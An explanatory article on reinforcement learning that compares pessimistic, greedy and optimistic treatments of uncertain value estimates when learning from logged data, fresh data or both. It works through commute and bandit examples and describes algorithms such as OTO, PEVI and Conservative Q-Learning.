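# Pessimistic and Optimistic Update Rules for Offline and Online Data in Reinforcement Learning

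## Logged data, fresh data and three ways to treat an uncertain estimate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it receives. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The agent looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. The agent can learn from experience it gathers itself, from a fixed record of past behaviour, or from both.

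The difference matters most for actions about which the agent has little evidence. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset usually lowers its value estimates for such actions, while one that gathers its own data usually leaves them unchanged or raises them to encourage exploration. An agent with both kinds of data needs some way to choose among these three treatments, and researchers disagree about what should determine the choice.

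### A commute in two steps

Suppose a newcomer moves into a flat and has to get to work. From home, they can take the bus, take the tram, or walk ten minutes to a station and continue by train or hired bike. The reward is minus the number of minutes spent, so a shorter trip earns a higher reward.

The previous tenant left a travel diary of a hundred mornings: 50 by bus, 48 on foot and by train, one on foot and by bike, and one by tram. The bus takes 40 minutes and the train 35. The one bike ride took 25 minutes instead of the usual 45 because of a tailwind, and the one tram trip took 50 minutes instead of the usual 30 because of a breakdown. The newcomer has only the recorded times and doesn't know about the tailwind or the breakdown.

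The Q-value of an action in a state is the total future reward to expect from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. For the bus it is simply −40. For the walk to the station it depends on what happens next, so the usual methods train the estimate towards a Bellman target, which adds the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

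Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A two-step commute doesn't need discounting, so γ = 1 here. Q-learning uses this target. Actor-critic methods, which train a separate policy alongside the Q-values, replace the maximum with the Q-value of the action that policy would choose.

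The target for walking to the station, computed from the diary, is −10 + max(−35, −25) = −35. This makes walking look better than taking the bus, but its true value is −45, which does not beat the bus. The diary contains 49 walks to the station, all ten minutes long, so the walk is about as well documented as anything in it. The error comes entirely from one lucky bike ride at the next step, which the maximum selected because its estimate was too high.

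### What interaction corrects

Offline data, or logged data, are a fixed set of recorded interactions that the learner did not choose and cannot extend. The policy that produced them is called the behaviour policy, or logging policy, and often nobody knows exactly what it was. Online data, or fresh data, are interactions that the learner collects during training. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common arrangement in between, in which the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from many of its own earlier policies. The buffer holds old data but, unlike an offline dataset, keeps growing as the agent acts.

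If the newcomer acts on the diary's estimates, they take the bike on the first morning. The ride takes 45 minutes, the average of the two rides becomes 35, the target for walking drops to −45, and the bus has the better estimate from then on. Levine and colleagues see this kind of correction as the reason online learners can recover from their own overestimates. The policy tries the actions it wrongly rates highly and observes that they are not good. An offline learner can't try them, so the inflated value stays in the Bellman target, and each further round of training can spread it to earlier states.

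Actions cause this trouble before states do. During offline training, the Q-function only receives states that occur in the data, but the target uses the value of whatever action the current policy prefers. That may be an out-of-distribution action, one that the data contain rarely or never in that state. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier experiment on a simulated running robot, in which the performance of an ordinary actor-critic method, trained purely offline, first improved and then collapsed. This looked like overfitting, but more data did not generally prevent it.

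When an agent interacts with its environment, exploitation corrects overestimates and exploration corrects underestimates (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021, *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Acting on the best current estimate showed that the bike's estimate was too high. The tram is underestimated because its only recorded trip was unusually slow, and an agent that always follows its best estimate will never take the tram and correct the error.

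In the same work, Ostrovski and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much it matters that an agent chooses its own actions. They trained pairs of identical Q-learning agents on Atari video games. Both agents in a pair learned from the same batches of experience in the same order, but only the active one chose the actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was sufficient for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents rated different actions best in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 games. In a second version, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data that the original kept producing. Its performance still decayed quickly in all but the easiest games.

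When the passive agent was trained on its twin's Bellman targets instead of its own, it stopped overestimating relative to the twin, but most of the performance gap remained, which complicates the bike story a little. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping (training estimates on other estimates) amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. They attribute the problem more to neural networks extrapolating wrongly where data are sparse. In their experiments, the passive agent did better when the active agent took more random actions. The experiment also suggests that whether data are fresh depends on the learner, since the samples that tested the active agent's mistakes were logged data for the passive agent.

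Collecting data online does not guarantee that errors in the Q-function's estimates will be corrected. *DisCor* (2020) documents cases in which corrective feedback was absent even though the Q-function was trained on data from the current policy or a replay buffer.

### Three treatments of one estimate

Let Q̂ be the estimated value of an action and w a width that expresses how uncertain the estimate is. The three update rules then differ in a sign:

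- pessimistic: Q̂ − w
- greedy: Q̂
- optimistic: Q̂ + w

In the simplest setting, a choice among K options with no change of state, *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) uses a width w of √(log(K/δ) / (2n)), where n counts the option's offline and online observations together and δ is a small number that controls how often the true value may fall outside the bounds. Four times as much data halves the width. A lower confidence bound (LCB) rule picks the option with the highest Q̂ − w, and an upper confidence bound (UCB) rule picks the option with the highest Q̂ + w.

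For the commute, a width of 20/√n minutes has the same form. The width is about 3 minutes for the bus and the train, and 20 minutes for the bike and the tram. The walk always takes ten minutes, so it needs no width.

| Option | Trips in the diary | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus from home | 50 | −43 | −40 | −37 |
| Tram from home | 1 | −70 | −50 | −30 |
| Train from station | 48 | −38 | −35 | −32 |
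| Bike from station | 1 | −45 | −25 | −5 |
| Walk to station, then the better of train and bike | 49 | −48 | −35 | −15 |

A pessimistic newcomer takes the bus every morning, because riding it doesn't change the estimates for the other options. A greedy newcomer wastes the first morning on the bike and then settles on the bus. An optimistic newcomer also starts with the bike. After that ride, the optimistic value of walking falls to about −31, and the tram, at −30, is now the best option. The optimistic newcomer takes the tram on the second morning, finds that it takes half an hour, and stays with it.

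Few methods for large problems compute w this explicitly. Some pessimistic methods never estimate uncertainty and instead keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy. This has a similar effect because the policy then seldom takes actions with unreliable value estimates.

Applied papers often call an update "optimistic" when it merely lacks the pessimism of offline methods. In *Adaptive Policy Learning for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2023) call their online update optimistic "compared with offline RL methods". In one version of their algorithm, the target for that update takes the smaller of two Q-estimates, which if anything lowers the value. By the definitions above, such an update is at most greedy. The distinction matters because only the optimistic newcomer ever finds the tram. From here on, "greedy" means no added penalty or bonus,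 and "optimistic" means that poorly covered actions receive a bonus, whatever label a paper uses.

### Coverage and mixed training

Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, measure it with a concentrability coefficient, which is the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a state and action to how often the data contain them. A value of 1 means that the data match the policy. The coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a state and action that the data lack. In the diary, counted by mornings, the coefficient is 2 for always taking the bus and 100 for always taking the tram.

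It matters a great deal which policies a method needs the data to cover. All-policy coverage requires a moderate coefficient for every policy under consideration, while single-policy coverage requires one only for the policy one hopes to match, usually the best. The diary covers the bus well but covers the tram, which is the best policy, badly. Jiang and Xie describe optimism as encouraging an agent to leave the current data distribution and pessimism as encouraging it to stay inside. Whether the agent can leave depends on the setting. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) points out that an online agent creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline agent has only the coverage that the behaviour policy's data provides.

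In offline-to-online learning, the agent trains first on offline data and then through online interaction. Hybrid learning is the broader term for learning from both sources, with or without a separate pre-training phase. Usage varies here too. Sentenac and colleagues reserve "hybrid" for work that aims to find a good policy with few samples or little computation, and "offline-to-online" for work that, like theirs, focuses on the reward collected during learning.

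Most experiments in this area report results on D4RL, a set of simulated tasks with accompanying datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released as a common benchmark. For the simulated running robots, the names of the datasets indicate the behaviour policy. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" contains everything in the replay buffer up to the point where training reached the medium level, and "medium-expert" mixes expert and weaker data in equal parts. The D4RL normalised score is

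100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

so that 0 is the level of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The scale remains in use: *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135 for the HalfCheetah robot, which puts a score of 50 at a return of about 5,927. The meaning of "expert" shifts from task to task, however. On the running robots it is a trained agent, which a better agent can beat, so scores above 100 are possible. In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, 100 stands for an estimate of the highest possible score, and results read roughly as the percentage of successful attempts.

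### Three goals

Which newcomer did best depends on what counts. Regret is the total reward lost during interaction compared with a benchmark policy, and there are two natural benchmarks. Over T rounds, Sentenac and colleagues define

- regret against the best policy as T · μ* − (sum of the expected rewards of the chosen options)
- regret against the behaviour policy as T · μ₀ − (the same sum)

where μ* is the mean reward of the best option and μ₀ that of the behaviour policy. The second quantity matters to anyone replacing a system that already works, and it turns negative when the newcomer outperforms the old habit.

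The suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner finally returns, so it ignores performance during learning. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider it alongside regret in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, for learners with both logged and fresh data.

In the commute example, the best policy takes 30 minutes, and following the tenant's habits takes about 42 on average. The three newcomers' results, rounded to whole minutes, are as follows.

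| Measure, in minutes | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret against the best policy, 1 morning | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Regret against the tenant, 1 morning | −2 | 13 | 13 |
| Regret against the best policy, 20 mornings | 200 | 215 | 25 |
| Regret against the tenant, 20 mornings | −49 | −34 | −224 |
| Suboptimality gap after 20 mornings | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Pessimism gives lower regret of both kinds over a single morning, but much higher regret over twenty. The example favours optimism because the newcomer needed only one bad trip to find the good option. With a dozen slow alternatives to rule out first, optimism would take much longer to make up for the bad trips. Still, the pattern agrees with Sentenac and colleagues, who favour pessimism for short deployments and optimism for long ones.

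The suboptimality gap measures only the final policy, so poor results during the search don't count against the learner. It can explore freely and be careful only about the policy it finally recommends. Huang and colleagues' algorithm therefore adds a bonus to the estimate while the agent collects data and subtracts a penalty when the agent selects its final policy. They also find that a small gap requires offline data that cover the best policy, while low regret benefits from data on inferior policies, because the agent then has fewer bad options left to try.

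An agent that has logged data and can still collect more can treat an uncertain estimate pessimistically, greedily or optimistically, and there are four views on how it should choose. The first is that the choice should depend on the source of the data, as in Adaptive Policy Learning, which updates pessimistically on logged samples and greedily on fresh ones. The second is that it should depend on how uncertain the estimate is, so that a poorly known action gets the same treatment wherever the sample came from. The third is that it should depend on the purpose of the policy, with optimism for a policy that is collecting data and pessimism for one that people will deploy. The fourth is that the agent doesn't have to choose, because with good enough coverage a plain greedy update on all the data needs neither a pessimistic penalty nor an optimistic bonus.

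## The choice in its simplest form: options with unequal past records

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with a fixed set of options and no states. The name comes from slot machines, and papers call the options arms. In each round the learner picks one of K options and receives a random reward. Each option i has a fixed mean reward μᵢ between 0 and 1. A choice doesn't affect the options in later rounds, so there is no Bellman target through which an error in one estimate could cause errors in others. The only remaining question is how to treat an option with few records. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) also uses bandits as a simple first case for UCB in online problems and LCB in offline ones.

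Sentenac and colleagues give the learner a log of m rewards, mᵢ of them from option i, before it plays T rounds. They treat the log as generated by a behaviour policy that picks option i with probability mᵢ/m. Each option's logged and new rewards come from the same distribution, so the learner pools them into one average.

### Two options and 104 records

Suppose option A has 100 records that average 0.6, and option B has 4 that average 0.5. With K = 2 and δ = 0.1, the width √(log(K/δ) / (2mᵢ)) is 0.12 for A and 0.61 for B.

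| Option | Records | Average | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 1.11 |

LCB picks A and UCB picks B. The interval for B is wider than the whole range of possible means, so the four records for B don't rule out any possible mean.

Suppose first that B's true mean is 0.5 and, for simplicity, that new rewards always equal the mean. UCB picks B 27 times before B's upper bound drops below A's, losing 2.7 in reward. Each round with A lowers A's upper bound a little, so UCB occasionally returns to B. Over 1,000 rounds, it picks B about 74 times and loses about 7.4. The loss can never exceed about 15, because with 150 records B's upper bound is below 0.6.

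Suppose that B's true mean is 0.7 and its four records were low by chance. LCB picks A in the first round. Every further round with A raises A's lower bound, while B's stays at −0.11, so LCB never switches to B. Its expected reward is 0.1 lower per round than B's, or 100 lower over 1,000 rounds. UCB picks B from the start and avoids this loss.

Either mistake loses 0.1 in reward over a single round. Over many rounds, the total loss from optimism levels off, while the loss from pessimism keeps growing. LCB's loss is much smaller when measured against the behaviour policy. That policy picks A 96% of the time, so it earns only 0.604 a round even if B is worth 0.7, and LCB falls behind it by less than 4 over 1,000 rounds.

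### What each rule can lose

LCB's protection against the behaviour policy follows from a short argument by Sentenac and colleagues. The highest of the K lower bounds is at least as high as any weighted average of them. If the weights are the options' shares of the log, the weighted average of the true means is exactly what the behaviour policy earns. Each lower bound is at most two widths below the true mean, as long as the confidence intervals hold. LCB's choice therefore falls short of the behaviour policy by at most twice the average width, a quantity they call β:

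β = (Σ √mᵢ / m) · √(2 log(K/δ))

In the example β is 0.28. Option B has by far the larger width but only 4% of the weight, so it contributes little.

The next table gives worst-case rates, up to constants and logarithmic factors, for two kinds of log. A balanced log has m/K records of each option, and a skewed log has all m records of a single option.

| Log | Regret against | Rule | 1 round | m rounds | T rounds, T much larger than m |
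|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Best option | UCB | √(K/m) | √(Km) | √(KT) |
| Balanced | Best option | LCB | √(K/m) | √(Km) | T√(K/m) |
| Balanced | Behaviour policy | UCB | √(K/m) | √(Km) | √(KT) |
| Balanced | Behaviour policy | LCB | √(K/m) | √(Km) | T√(K/m) |
| Skewed | Best option | UCB | 1 | √(Km) | √(KT) |
| Skewed | Best option | LCB | 1 | m | T |
| Skewed | Behaviour policy | UCB | 1 | √(Km) | √(KT) |
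| Skewed | Behaviour policy | LCB | 1/√m | √m | T/√m |

The rates against the best option are tight, but some of the rates against the behaviour policy are only upper bounds. On the fully skewed log, for example, LCB repeats the one recorded option, so its loss relative to the behaviour policy is zero.

Pessimism has little benefit when the log is balanced. All confidence widths are equal at the start, so both rules begin with the option that has the best average, and UCB is better in the long run. When the log is skewed, the better rule depends on the benchmark. LCB can lose a constant amount per round compared with the best option, but it has the better bound against the behaviour policy until T reaches about Km, where its bound of T/√m equals UCB's √(KT). With 20 options and 2,000 records, this happens at about 40,000 rounds.

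Sentenac and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on UCB's worst-case regret against the best option by more than logarithmic factors, whatever the horizon. UCB is therefore enough for someone who cares only about that measure. The conflict arises only when regret against the behaviour policy also matters.

### Offline, the worst case doesn't decide

With T = 1 the problem is purely offline, and one might expect theory to favour LCB clearly. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, showed that the usual worst-case criterion does not. They studied all rules that pick the option with the highest value of

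average reward + c/√mᵢ

A negative c gives LCB, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive c gives UCB. For every c within the normal confidence range, the expected loss is at most 12√(log(K/δ) / min mᵢ). No algorithm can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√(min mᵢ), so all these rules are equally good up to a logarithmic factor. This is because the criterion is the loss under the worst possible means for a fixed number of records. The option with the fewest records may be slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and the log has too little data to determine which, so each rule is wrong in one of the two cases.

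The rules perform differently on particular logs. LCB does well if at least one good option has many records. UCB needs many records of every option worse than some good one, because otherwise it may pick a bad option that has too few records to rule out. The bound for the greedy rule is small only if both conditions hold. In simulations with 100 options, LCB performed best when the log had many records of the best or tenth-best option and few of the rest. UCB performed best when the log had very few records of the good options and plenty of the others.

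Logs of the first kind seem more common. Xiao and colleagues show that if chance decides which s of the K options get many records, LCB has a better bound than UCB with probability at least 1 − 1/C(K, s), where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s options out of K. This minimum is 1/2 with one well-recorded option out of two, and 251/252 with five out of ten. The calculation compares upper bounds rather than actual losses, but their simulations gave similar results.

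They then looked for a rule that comes close to the best possible result on every problem, which is a standard goal in online bandits. No such rule exists for offline data. For any algorithm, there is a problem on which its loss is arbitrarily many times that of some other algorithm that is also worst-case optimal. The proof uses two mirror-image problems with two options each. An algorithm can do extremely well on one problem by leaning towards the first option, or on the other by leaning towards the second, but not on both.

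A weighted criterion finally separates the rules. It divides the loss on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when the estimator is told which option is best. Under this criterion, LCB is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the ratio for UCB and for the greedy rule can grow without limit. LCB does well because its choice is never worse than the best option by more than twice the best option's width. In the example, this bound is 0.24 if A is best and 1.22 if B is. Jiang and Xie use the same fact to explain why single-policy coverage is enough for pessimism.

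How strongly this result supports pessimism is debatable. The weighting requires little of an algorithm when the best option has few records, and those are the problems on which LCB fails. Xiao and colleagues present the result only as describing when pessimism helps, namely when the log contains good information about the best option's value. *Bayesian Design Principles for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers the dilemma insoluble in the worst case and uses average regret instead, which leads to Thompson sampling.

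If the behaviour policy was competent, how often it chose each option is evidence of which option is best. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) fixes the best option's concentrability coefficient C*, which in a bandit is one divided by that option's share of the log. LCB then has a suboptimality gap of about √(C*/m), and no algorithm does better when C* is at least 2. If the best option makes up more than half of the log, however, a much better rule is to ignore the rewards and pick the most frequent option. The error of this rule shrinks exponentially with m. UCB's online guarantees have no comparable exception, so LCB is not simply UCB with the sign reversed. The exception disappears in contextual bandits, where the rewards depend on an observed situation, and LCB is optimal for every C* if there are at least two such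 situations.

### An algorithm that switches between the rules

The learner often doesn't know whether the log contains a good option, and sometimes doesn't know how long it will be in use. Sentenac and colleagues propose an algorithm, OTO ("offline to online"), which decides in every round whether its budget allows it to follow UCB. The idea comes from *Conservative Bandits* (2016), in which the learner has a default option and may explore only as long as a budget stays positive. OTO isn't given a default, so it builds one from the log.

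1. Before the first round, OTO takes the highest lower bound of any option and subtracts αβ. The result is the safe benchmark g. The user sets the parameter α, which controls how much exploration is allowed.
2. In each round, it finds the option that UCB would pick and the option that LCB would pick, using all data so far. For the lower bounds it uses the highest value each has reached, so they never fall.
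3. It computes an exploration budget with three parts. For every past round in which it followed UCB, it adds the current lower bound of the option it picked, minus g. It adds the same difference for the option that UCB wants now. Finally it adds αβ for every past round in which it followed LCB and for every round still to come after this one.
4. If the budget is positive, it follows UCB. Otherwise it follows LCB.

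The first two parts cautiously estimate what exploration has earned relative to the benchmark, and they are usually negative early on. The third part relies on every LCB round being worth at least αβ more than g. OTO counts this surplus for all remaining rounds, as if it would follow LCB until the end.

In the example with α = 0.2, αβ is 0.056 and g is 0.42. A first try of B costs 0.53 of the budget, since B's lower bound is −0.11. The horizon then decides what happens:

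- With 10 rounds, the advance credit is only 0.51, and OTO plays A throughout.
- With 50 rounds, the credit is 2.77, and OTO starts with B. If B keeps returning 0.5, the budget runs out after eight tries and OTO plays A for the other 42 rounds. It loses 0.8, compared with about 3 for UCB. If B returns 0.7, its lower bound rises fast enough to keep the budget positive, and OTO stays with B.
- With 1,000 rounds, the budget never runs out in either case and OTO does the same as UCB.

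A learner with a known horizon therefore explores first and becomes cautious later, if at all. Information is worth most when there are many rounds left to use it. A seemingly more natural budget, which credited LCB rounds with their actual lower bounds, performed worse. Those bounds rise as the algorithm samples the safe option more, so the budget recovered near the end and the algorithm resumed exploring when it was too late to benefit.

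When the horizon is unknown, OTO starts by assuming two rounds and doubles the assumed horizon whenever it proves too short. It also shrinks δ over time as δ₀/t². Each doubling releases new budget and sets off a short burst of exploration. Doubling reduces performance somewhat even when UCB is the better rule, because OTO falls back on LCB at the end of the shorter assumed horizons.

The parameter α moves the algorithm between its two components. At α = 0 the budget is never positive and OTO is identical to LCB. A large α makes it behave like UCB. The main theorem describes the trade-off. With probability at least 1 − 2Tδ, for every round t up to T,

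- regret against the behaviour policy ≤ t(1 + α)β, or t(1 + 2α)β if the horizon is unknown
- regret against the best option ≤ Σ Δᵢ · max(0, 4 log(K/δ)/Δᵢ² − mᵢ) + 12K log(K/δ)/(αβ) + K

where Δᵢ is the difference between the best mean and the mean of option i. LCB's own bound against the behaviour policy is about tβ, so OTO gives up a factor of 1 + α. The sum in the second line has the same form as UCB's bound, and in it every logged record of an inferior option saves one online trial. The term with αβ in the denominator is the price of the budget, and it doesn't grow with t. If the log concentrates on a few options, β is roughly 1/√m and the price is roughly K√m/α. Setting α = √K reduces it to √(Km), which is UCB's own rate at m rounds.

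The theorem describes growth rates and guarantees little at small sizes. In the two-option example, one term of its bound on the loss is already about 1,270, more than any rule could lose in 1,000 rounds. We have to judge from the experiments whether OTO is useful in practice.

### Simulations and advertisements

In the first test, ten of the 20 options had 200 past records each, and the other ten had none. The recorded options gave an average reward of 0.5. In one version of the test, all the unrecorded options gave 0.25, and in a second version, one of them gave 0.75. Sentenac and colleagues averaged the results over 200 runs for horizons of 200 and 2,000 rounds.

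In the first version, LCB won at both horizons. OTO followed UCB until its budget ran out, then switched permanently to LCB. In the second version, the best option was missing from the log. LCB still beat UCB over 200 rounds because UCB hadn't finished exploring. Over 2,000 rounds, UCB won by a wide margin, and OTO never switched away from it.

The second test used mobile advertising records from Avazu. Each option was a model that predicted clicks and showed the advertisement it rated most likely to be clicked. The researchers let one model choose among ten advertisements 30,000 times, logged the outcomes, and trained six new models on this log. On held-out data from the log, the best new model had a prediction error of 0.566, compared with 0.666 for the deployed model. On an unbiased sample of advertisements, the new model did worse, with an error of 0.640 compared with 0.394 for the deployed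 model. More records of the same kind would not have revealed this, because the deployed model had selected which advertisements entered the log.

In the bandit stage, the log provided evidence only about the deployed model. When one candidate was better than that model, LCB earned more than UCB over 3,000 rounds but less over 300,000. When all candidates were worse, LCB earned more at both horizons, but its lead shrank as the horizon grew. OTO came close to the better rule each time, and α values of 0.3 and 1 gave nearly the same results. The model with the best held-out score did worse than all three algorithms in every case. The setting that favours exploration is somewhat artificial, because to get a candidate that beat the deployed model, the researchers had to train it on the original unbiased data, which a company would rarely still have.

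The follow-up *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the budget to options that share information. In a linear bandit, each option is a list of d features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights, so data on one option also provide information about the others. Regret then depends on d rather than on the number of options. The algorithm gets no budget in advance for future rounds. It must first build up its budget by playing LCB, so it starts cautiously and explores later, the reverse of OTO with a known horizon.

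They tested it with 100 options, 20 features and a log of 100 records that covered only ten inferior options. Over 8,000 rounds, the algorithm followed LCB at first, and later its regret grew as slowly as UCB's. When the log included the best option, LCB had almost no regret and the new algorithm had slightly more because it explored. These results are averages of only five runs. The theoretical guarantee against the log improves with the total number of records, regardless of what they cover. Chandak and colleagues list this limitation as an open problem, together with logs from a behaviour policy that adapted while collecting data.

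### What changes when there are states

The budget depends on the fact that, in a bandit, a round with the safe option always earns the safe reward, whatever the learner did before. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this fails once actions change the state. An action can look harmless for one step but lead to a state from which the learner can no longer perform well. Returning to the safe policy may then not rebuild the budget, because the safe policy now acts in a state it would never have reached by itself.

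Even the constraint is hard to state. Long-run average rewards are a poor guide to the next hundred steps. Comparing the rewards actually received is too strict, since even the optimal policy can earn low rewards by chance. Garcelon and colleagues use the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner has actually used. The problem becomes much more like a bandit problem if the agent acts in episodes of fixed length that all begin in the same state. Each episode then counts as one round and each complete policy as one option, and bad states don't carry over to the next episode.

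For such episodic problems with small numbers of states, *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) cites a budget-based algorithm with regret of order

√(H³SAN) + H³SAΔ₀ / (κ(κ + Δ₀))

for N episodes of H steps, S states and A actions. Δ₀ is the safe policy's distance from the optimum and κ is the loss that the user tolerates. As in OTO, the price of caution is a separate term that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. But the algorithm starts from a known safe policy, whereas OTO has to find one in the log.

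In a bandit, LCB's loss is at most twice the width of the best option. With states, pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty at every step, and Chen and colleagues bound its loss by 2/(1 − γ) times the average penalty over all the states and actions that the best policy visits. A good record of the first action is therefore not enough to make the bound small.

Such a log can be extremely hard to obtain without interaction. In bandits, data from a fixed policy are about as useful as data collected adaptively. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that this is no longer true in problems with states. Even with the best behaviour policy chosen in advance, finding a policy within ε of the optimum can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² episodes. In a corridor where the agent must choose correctly between two actions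 20 times in a row, a random policy reaches the end about once in a million episodes, while an adaptive learner can remember how far it got and continue from there.

Logs from a nearly optimal policy avoid this problem, and according to the same paper, the promising results in offline reinforcement learning almost always come from such logs. The behaviour policy in the benchmarks is typically a good policy with some noise added. Xiao, Lee and colleagues consider this unrealistic and warn that it steers research towards algorithms that exploit it, particularly pessimistic ones.

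## Pessimistic updates on logged data

The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, and pessimism guards against this error. In a bandit, the learner makes this error once, when it picks an option, but in a problem with states, the Bellman target takes a maximum at every step, so the errors add up.

### How noise turns into overestimation

Suppose a task takes five steps and offers ten actions at each step. Every action leads to the same next state, and its rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so all true values are 0. The learner averages the recorded rewards for each action, takes the highest average and passes it back to the previous step.

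If the log has one record of each action, the highest of the ten estimates at the last step is 1.54 on average. Every target at the fourth step includes this 1.54, and taking the maximum there adds another 1.54. By the first step, the estimate has reached 7.7.

| Records at each step | Average error added per step | Average error at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of every action | 0.15 | 0.8 |
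| 100 of nine actions, 1 of the tenth | 0.48 | 2.4 |
| 1 of every action | 1.54 | 7.7 |

In a task with ten actions, one action that rarely appears in the data triples the error, even if the other nine are well documented. A greedy learner picks that action 44% of the time, although it is no better than the others. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a spurious correlation, because the learner chooses the action using the same data that produced the error in its estimate. If someone chose the action before looking at the data, its estimate would be right on average.

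A long log doesn't necessarily help the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that for any log size of at least 500 records, there is a bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which more than 90% of the records come from the best option, yet the greedy rule earns almost 0.3 less than that option on average.

Neural networks make the problem worse because raising the Q-value of a recorded action during training tends to raise the values of similar, unrecorded actions too. If the policy selects one of those actions, its raised value enters the next target, and the overestimates compound, as *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) describes.

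Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far value estimates learned from logged data can drift. They used D4RL data from a partly trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. When they trained two Q-networks and used the smaller estimate, a common precaution in online learning, the predicted value exceeded the true one by about 26 trillion. With twenty networks, the excess was still 885,000. An ordinary actor-critic method scored 0.8 on this dataset, while behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 29.

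### Subtracting a confidence width

Four algorithms from 2020 and 2021 represent the main forms of pessimism and are still reference points. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) opens its chapter on offline learning with the pessimism principle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one of the four, TD3+BC, as a simple and strong baseline.

For example, the log for one state might have 99 records of a common action with an estimated value of 1, and one record of a rare action with an estimated value of 2. The rare action's true value is 0, but its only recorded outcome was lucky. A greedy learner chooses the rare action and passes a value of 2 back to earlier states.

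Pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), the algorithm of Jin and colleagues, starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it computes

Q̂(s, a) = estimated reward + estimated value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

PEVI clips the result to the range of rewards still obtainable, chooses the best action and passes that action's value back to the previous step. The width Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, the error of the estimated target is at most Γ for every state and action. In a small problem, Γ is roughly proportional to 1/√n, as in a bandit. With Γ = 3/√n, the common action gets 0.70 and the rare one gets −1, which clipping raises to 0, so PEVI takes the common action.

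The penalties propagate backwards as the errors did, so an action with thousands of records still gets a low value if it leads to states with few records.

In large problems the learner can't count visits to each state. When rewards and transitions are linear in a list of features φ of the state and action, Jin and colleagues use the width β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where the matrix Λ summarizes the features in the log. A rare action then gets a small penalty if its features resemble those of well-recorded actions. Deep networks have no equally dependable width. Kumar and colleagues remark that offline methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally performed poorly, because the estimates have to be very accurate.

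### Lowering the Q-values of unsupported actions

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) does without an uncertainty estimate. In its usual version, the Q-function minimises

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over recorded actions] + ½ · squared Bellman error

The sum runs over all actions, recorded or not, and its logarithm acts as a smooth maximum. Minimising it pushes down whichever Q-values are highest, while the subtracted average pushes the recorded actions back up. If the Q-values sit in a table, the result is

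Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1)

Here π_β is the action's share of the records in that state, and μ is its share under a policy that picks actions in proportion to exp Q. In the example with α = 0.05, the Q-value settles at 0.35 for the rare action and 1.02 for the common one. At those values, μ is 34% for the rare action while π_β is 1%, and this mismatch lowers the rare action's value by 1.65.

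The common action ends up slightly above its target. Kumar and colleagues accept this because they need a lower bound only on the policy's average value, not on every Q-value. They also tested a version without the upward push, and that version gives a lower bound on every Q-value. On Hopper data that included expert behaviour, it underestimated the true value by 151, while standard CQL underestimated it by 43.

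CQL's penalty depends on an action's share of the records, whereas PEVI's depends on how many records the action has. If the log were a hundred times longer with the same shares, and the rare action's hundred records still averaged 2, PEVI's width would shrink to 0.3 and PEVI would now correctly choose the rare action. CQL with the same α would still value that action at 0.35. Kumar and colleagues show that a smaller α is enough as data accumulate, so α should fall as the log grows.

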